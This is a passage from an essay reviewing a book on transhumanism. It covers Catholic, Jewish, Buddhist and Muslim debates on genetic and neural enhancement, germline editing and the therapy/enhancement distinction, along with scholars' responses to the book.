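This is a forecast about what people will do, and it could be right even if the distinction is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports him up to a point. It predicts that attempts to single out "enhancement technologies" for special regulation will fail, because the same technique can serve both purposes. But legislators could regulate uses instead, as many already do with drugs. For example, a doctor may prescribe a steroid to a patient, and a sports authority may ban the same steroid in competition.

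In medicine, the line between therapy and enhancement mostly marks the limit of what doctors and insurers owe to patients. Someone who wants an enhancement has no right to demand it from a doctor, and an insurance plan may fairly exclude it, but this doesn't make the enhancement wrong. Tham and Austriaco both want the line to also separate what parents may do from what they may not.

Defining the line between therapy and enhancement by normal human function would not help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, critics of that approach ask whether engineers should make powered wheelchairs slow down at the distance where a walker would tire, so as not to "enhance" their users. Austriaco avoids this difficulty by appealing to disease, but his distinction then depends on what counts as a disease. Mirkes (2019), in *Transhumanist Medicine*, a Catholic critique of the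 movement, describes the Harvard geneticist George Church's hope of reversing ageing, which his company treats as a disease to cure. Tham's suspicion is persuasive here because, if ageing is a disease, an edit that lets people live to 130 is preventive medicine, and Austriaco's therapeutic category includes one of the main aims of transhumanism.

The first gene-edited babies are a hard case of this kind. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, trying to disable a gene called CCR5 so that they would resist HIV. *Biotechnological challenges*, an article on the scope of genome editing, classes the experiment as an enhancement because the embryos were healthy and most people lack this protection. By Austriaco's definition its aim was therapeutic, since it was meant to prevent a disease. Both descriptions are accurate, but we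 cannot judge from either whether He acted rightly. Most of his critics objected to the risk he took with the children, and one can share that objection without deciding whether the experiment was therapy or enhancement.

### The Vatican's position and the state of germline editing

The Vatican's main statement on the subject is *Dignitas personae* (2008), an instruction from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the office then responsible for Catholic doctrine. *Dutch Christian Faith Leaders Deliberating Human Germline Gene Editing*, a study of clergy and other church leaders, summarises its objections. Under the instruction, germline editing to cure disease is impermissible because the risks to the children are too high in the present state of research. The editing also depends on IVF, which separates conception from the union of a married couple and often leads to the destruction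 of embryos. Enhancement also raises concerns about a "eugenic mentality" and discrimination against people who lack the favoured traits. Tham quotes the passage, which adds that such traits "do not constitute what is specifically human".

None of these objections applies to the sickle cell treatment that Austriaco describes. The first two could also weaken. Research might reduce the risks, and Tham notes that some Catholic moral theologians would accept, at least hypothetically, correcting genetic defects in a couple's eggs or sperm before conception without IVF. The objection to enhancement depends less on the state of the science. Even so, Pope John Paul II took a more open view in 1983, when he set out conditions under which genetic enhancement might be morally possible.

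Some Catholic scholars think the official teaching leaves too much unsettled. *Germ-line genetic engineering*, a Thomist article, looks for limits that would apply even if the procedure were safe. It argues that changing the genome for the sake of future generations isn't therapy, because there is no identifiable patient. If a scientist corrects a faulty gene in a sperm cell, a healthy child may be born, but nobody has recovered from anything. On this view, germline correction would fall outside Austriaco's therapeutic category even when it targets a fatal disease. The argument is weaker for an existing embryo, because Catholics regard it as a human being, who could therefore be a patient.

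Editing embryos is also less useful than it sounds. Mirkes describes an experiment in which Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used CRISPR on 58 embryos to correct a mutation that can cause sudden death in young athletes. She gives a success rate of about 72 per cent, but the sperm donor carried only one copy of the faulty gene, so about half of the embryos would have been free of it anyway. Many scientists who oppose germline editing therefore say that couples can use IVF and pick an unaffected embryo instead. Tham rejects this alternative because the clinic discards the affected embryos.

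In *To Be or Not to Be Human*, Scarnecchia (2025) explains that the US Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any clinical trial that uses an embryo with a heritable change, and that federal money may not pay for such work. Privately funded laboratory research faces no comparable federal ban. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui for his experiment. Somatic treatment has moved much further, and the FDA has approved gene therapies for several conditions, including sickle cell disease. Regulators have so far kept inherited changes separate from the treatment of living patients, which is some evidence against Tham's forecast, though the twins born from He's experiment show that one determined researcher can ignore the rules.

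Scarnecchia would keep the restrictions even for cures. He appeals to the precautionary principle, which requires people who propose a risky change to show that it is safe. Pope Francis endorsed this principle for the environment in *Laudato si'* (2015). Scarnecchia also worries that editing is becoming easier. CRISPR-GPT, a system built on large language models, helps researchers choose targets and plan experiments, even if they have never edited a gene. Precaution is a good reason to wait, but it gives less guidance on what to do if editing is ever shown to be safe, which is the situation Tham wanted to consider.

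### Memory, mood and brain implants

Several of these objections don't apply to adults who alter their own brains, because they can consent, their children do not inherit the change, and no one has designed them. Catholic guidance on altering brains is also less settled. Pinsent and Biggins, two scholars at Oxford, find that Catholic culture has been good at producing external enhancements with a therapeutic purpose, but that Catholic views of internal ones are neither clear-cut nor easy to establish.

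In his discussion of fortitude, Tham says that technical attempts to erase or replace a person's memories may be a loss, because he thinks we keep our identity only through suffering. He also takes up a concern from the President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), that people who owe their happiness to artificial means may become superficial and less brave when life hurts them. A soldier might take a drug that dulls painful memories because nightmares keep him from working, and a widower might take it because he would rather not miss his wife. Tham's concern fits the widower, whose grief is part of having loved her, but it hardly fits the soldier, who may need the drug to get his life back. "Only through suffering" is also too strong, since people know who they are from their friendships and work as well.

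The two men would get the same pill, so the drift from therapy to enhancement is a question here as well. Mirkes sees a consistent pattern in which doctors first give a technology to the sick, and healthy people then take it up. Her best example is modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy that some healthy people take to work better. Sagasti Pazos (2023), in *The therapeutic principle facing cognitive enhancement by drugs*, likewise notes reports of healthy people taking such drugs without a prescription to improve their memory, concentration and reactions. When Mirkes wrote, the pattern was still mostly a prediction for brain implants. Patients had used them to steer wheelchairs and artificial limbs, but the claims about healthy users came largely from futurists and from companies with a commercial interest. The drift may also be slower for implants because surgery is a much bigger step than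 taking a pill.

Mirkes also objects that a better memory may not be better for the person who has it. The brain normally discards trivial memories, such as hours spent in a waiting room, and sometimes blocks out a trauma. A drug or implant that interfered with this could leave its user unable to forget either. Anna, the barrister who wants to recall case files word for word, would have to ask whether her implant would also make her remember quarrels with her husband that precisely.

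Mirkes supports the point with a claim from evolutionary scientists that natural selection has already given humans the right amount of memory. That is doubtful, because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and have children, and they did not have to learn case files. But the claim does give Anna a reason to want a device that her surgeon can switch off, and to want evidence from other users before the operation.

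## The chapters from other religions and the book's reception

The last part of the book has one chapter each on Buddhism, Islam and Judaism. Judging by the titles on Routledge's contents list, the three chapters address different questions. Maria Angela Falà writes about the development of biotechnology, Mirko Garasic writes about questions of human enhancement in the Jewish tradition, and only Ilhamallah Chiara Ferrero writes about transhumanism as a whole. Falà's and Garasic's conclusions are not clear from the titles, and they need not match or contradict Ferrero's, since judging a particular technique is different from judging transhumanism.

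Ferrero also had the least earlier work to build on. Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University's School of Computing and Communications, surveys the field in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024), an article in the journal *Religions*. He finds that most writing on religion and transhumanism deals with Jewish, Christian and Buddhist traditions. Apart from one full-length book, he lists only six treatments from Muslim perspectives, including Ferrero's.

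### Ferrero on the higher and the lower

The passages that Ali quotes from Ferrero's eight-page chapter show its main ideas. She thinks of reality as a vertical order with God at the top and matter at the bottom. Human beings stand in the middle and mediate "between Heaven and Earth". She takes our upright posture as a sign that we are naturally turned towards Heaven. In her view, our task is to contemplate eternal realities and then translate them into life in this world, using a "universal intellect" that she ranks above reason.

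Many older Muslim and Christian philosophers distinguished reason from intellect, though modern readers tend to use the two words for the same thing. For them, reason moves step by step from premises to a conclusion, as when a judge works out whether a contract is valid, while the intellect grasps a truth directly. Ferrero's mediator needs the intellect because no chain of inferences would amount to contemplating God.

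Her charge against transhumanism depends on this order. She writes that the reductionism behind the movement "dissolves the high into the low", and reality into "materiality". Immortality illustrates the point, though the example may not be hers. Muslims hope for a life that God will give them after death and resurrection. A transhumanist who wants to upload his mind to a computer also hopes to live for ever, but through a physical process that never stops. On Ferrero's view, this would not be true immortality, because a physical process remains at the bottom of the order however long it lasts.

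She contrasts this with spiritual realisation, which in Islam, she says, "entails overcoming the individual's consciousness" and purifying oneself by degrees before God, the only reality. This is close to what Sufis, the mystics of Islam, call *fana*, the annihilation of the self. Sandberg's argument for morphological freedom begins with an individual's desires and derives a right to act on them, whereas Ferrero thinks the individual who has those desires needs to be overcome.

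Ferrero's charge is against a philosophy that many transhumanists hold, and it doesn't rule out any particular drug or device. A neurologist can treat epilepsy with an implant without holding any view about the soul, and a devout Muslim could have the same operation as Anna, the barrister who wants perfect recall, and go on praying. Some transhumanists would also deny that they hold the philosophy. Others, such as Lincoln Cannon, would deny that materialism drags anything down. Cannon thinks the soul is material but still expects humanity to become divine.

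Ferrero and Baggot nearly agree here. When Baggot says that transhumanists are "settling for too little", he too means that they look for more of the present life when a different kind of life is on offer. Yet his charge of Manichaeism, that transhumanists despise matter, seems to conflict with her charge that they recognise nothing else. Both charges can be true of the same person. Someone who thinks that a mind is a pattern of information will believe that it always needs some physical carrier, which leaves no place for an immaterial spirit, but will also regard any particular body as replaceable.

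### Ali, Jackson and the "Supermuslim"

The full-length book on Ali's list is Roy Jackson's *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020), which Ali wrote his article to oppose. Jackson, a philosopher of religion at the University of Gloucestershire, wants Muslims to help shape transhumanism. He says on his publisher's website that Islam's texts and its rich tradition of philosophy, literature, poetry and science can help people explore what they might become, and that the tradition also contains a warning about losing our humanity. In his last chapter, *Transcending the Human*, he draws parallels between transhumanist thought and Muslim thinkers including al-Ghazali, Rumi and above all Muhammad Iqbal (1877–1938), the Indian poet and philosopher who wrote about *khudi*, or selfhood.

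Jackson's argument relies heavily on the Perfect Human, a Sufi ideal that Iqbal took up. He believes that Iqbal's Perfect Human, Nietzsche's Overhuman and the transhuman converge. He drafts four affirmations for a future Muslim Transhumanist Association, whose members would work to eliminate pain, poverty, injustice and death.

Jackson reasoned that if God is immortal and perfect, humans can be too. Ali quotes Ferrero three times against this, once in his main text and twice in his notes. He first quotes her to show that Muslim writers place human transformation in the heart or in consciousness, though they connect it with outward action. He adds that when Sufis speak of the Perfect Human, they mean someone who is perfect as a human being but still finite.

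The most interesting use of Ferrero comes in a disagreement between Ali and Jackson. Jackson thinks transhumanists want to expand human beings towards the God-like, not reduce them to the mechanical. He borrows the sociologist Steve Fuller's word "theomimesis" for the attempt to acquire God's point of view. He sees an early secular version in Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and finds the same idea, under other names, in Islam. Ali replies that this confuses two faculties, because Descartes was talking about reason, while the earlier Muslim philosophers who wrote about becoming God-like were talking about the intellect. Ali takes the distinction from the scholar Oludamini Ogunnaike and quotes Ferrero's passage on the universal intellect in support.

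If they are right, an implant that made its user reason a thousand times faster would not bring her closer to what those philosophers had in mind. This is a good answer to Jackson, whose argument requires the Muslim and transhumanist ideals to be the same kind of thing. It is less convincing to a secular transhumanist, who will want some evidence that a faculty above reason exists. Jackson himself wonders in the book whether he is pushing his analogies too far.

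### Where Ali leaves Ferrero behind

Ali draws on Ferrero's metaphysics for only part of his case. His main thesis is that transhumanism is a technological form of white supremacy and that Jackson, whatever his intentions, is assimilating Islam to it. When Jackson writes that "we want Islam to be taken seriously", Ali asks who, if not transhumanists, is supposed to take it seriously.

Ali cites a 2013 survey in which 85.4 per cent of transhumanists described themselves as white, 3.3 per cent as Asian and 1.0 per cent as black. In 2017, 82 per cent of the faculty speakers at Singularity University, a leading organisation in the movement, were identifiably white. Ali traces these figures to the colonial period, when Europeans counted themselves as human and ranked other peoples below. Those peoples have since contested that ranking, and he thinks white Westerners have responded by adding a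 new top rank, the transhuman, which keeps other peoples below them even if they are now counted as human.

The figures fit this history, but they also fit a more ordinary one, in which the movement simply recruited well-paid technical people in rich countries. Ali accepts that one could call the demographics insufficient by themselves, and he relies on critical race theory and decolonial thought for the rest of his argument. His treatment of exceptions is a weakness. He describes transhumanists in India as speaking "regional dialects" of a white global language, and if he treats exceptions this way, it is hard to see how any number of Indian or Nigerian transhumanists could count as evidence against his thesis.

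Ali's point about access does not depend on the thesis. Jackson follows Bostrom in making "wide access" to technology a condition of the transhumanist project. Ali objects that wide access need not be equal access, and that the condition does not settle whether such access is desirable in itself.

Ali's argument is mostly about relations among people, so most of his political objection would lapse if the movement's leaders were Muslims in Cairo and Jakarta who shared out every implant equally. Ferrero's objection would still apply so long as those leaders expected a device to purify people spiritually, because her argument is about the relation between human beings and God.

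Ali tries to make Ferrero's metaphysical complaint the start of a political history. Ferrero says that transhumanists flatten the order that runs from God down to matter. Ali suggests that once this order collapsed, rational "Man", meaning European man, took God's place, and that a hierarchy of races came with him. The chronology is awkward, though, because the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century believed firmly in an order with God at the top and still ranked peoples.

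Ali's history is also uncomfortable for the Catholic side of the book. Drawing on the historian David Noble, he traces the modern enthusiasm for technology to Western Christians from the twelfth century onwards. They hoped to recover the perfection Adam had before the Fall and to arm themselves against the Antichrist, whom they often identified with Muhammad or with Muslims generally. Baggot's chapter presents transhumanism as the work of people who had given up the Christian story. His later article comes closer to Noble's view, since its list of forerunners begins with a thirteenth-century friar, but he treats what transhumanists took from Christianity as a distortion of it. Noble argues that Christians themselves had already made technology a religious project.

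### A Muslim case for transhumanism

Not all Muslim scholars share Ferrero and Ali's view. Ghandour (2025), a theologian at the University of Hamburg, sides with Jackson in *Beyond Muslim Concerns About Transhumanism*. He argues that aims such as defeating disease, improving human abilities and even pursuing immortality are compatible with at least some Muslim theologies.

Ghandour argues against Muslim critics who hold that God created human beings in a finished form. They often cite Qur'an 95:4, which describes creation in the "best of forms". He answers that human beings evolved, so their nature has never been fixed, and that they have been improving themselves since they first wore clothes and mastered fire. He accepts that this means reading the Qur'anic creation story as myth, a narrative that gives a community its meaning rather than a report of events. Many Muslims would reject that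 reading, which would leave them with much less reason to accept the rest of his case.

Ghandour has another argument that works even for readers who take the stories literally. In the Qur'an, Noah lives for centuries. Muslim tradition also tells of al-Khidr, who will not die until the end of time, and the jurist al-Nawawi (d. 1277) reported that most scholars believed him to be alive. Muslims admire this longevity, so Ghandour asks why they call it "playing God" when someone proposes to give everyone a long life by technical means. A critic can reply that a gift from God to a chosen person differs from a product, but the critic then concedes that a very long life is not bad in itself.

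Ferrero could concede that too. She objects that a longer life is not spiritual realisation, and that a man of nine hundred may be no nearer to God than a much younger one. Ghandour cites a verse about people who would like to live a thousand years, which would not save them from judgement (2:96). He takes it as evidence that extreme longevity is conceivable and no threat to God's justice, but it supports Ferrero's view equally well, since it implies that longevity is not what matters most.

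Ghandour's objection to sentences that begin "in Islam" does apply to Ferrero. He puts "Islam" in quotation marks because he thinks the word reduces the many beliefs and practices that Muslims have produced to a single fixed thing. Ferrero's statement about overcoming individual consciousness has this form. It describes a Sufi path well, but a Muslim who understands religious life mainly as obedience to God's law might not recognise it. It is safer to treat her claim as one Muslim view of transhumanism.

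Ghandour does not treat enhancement as simply good, and he ends by asking who decides what counts as an improvement. Baggot asked Sandberg nearly the same question in Madrid.

### Independent notice of the book

Ali's article is the clearest scholarly use of the book so far, but it is a narrow one. He lists only Ferrero's chapter out of seventeen, and he uses it in a dispute about Islam that has little to do with the editors' question of which enhancements are good for people. Even in that dispute, the chapter has not become a standard reference. Ghandour names eight authors who have written on transhumanism from Muslim perspectives, including Ali but not Ferrero.

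No independent review of the book has been found. Other notices, such as the Athenaeum's reprint of Routledge's description and Baggot's talk at John Cabot University, come from people connected with the book. Cannon's reply to Baggot is independent, but it is about the later article on eschatology.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV discussed transhumanism in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), though most of the letter is about artificial intelligence. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, he continues a recent trend of warnings about the serious dangers of transhumanism and posthumanism. He also insists that neither he nor the Church opposes technological progress, which is consistent with the book's stated aim of discussing both promises and perils. The Vatican had judged particular procedures in *Dignitas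 personae*, and the book asks what makes an enhancement good for human beings, which may not depend on who owns the technology. Leo puts more emphasis on ownership. He wants to free technology from "monopolistic control", open it to debate and restore it to "the plurality of human cultures", so he is closer to Ali's questions about power than to Ferrero's about Heaven and Earth.
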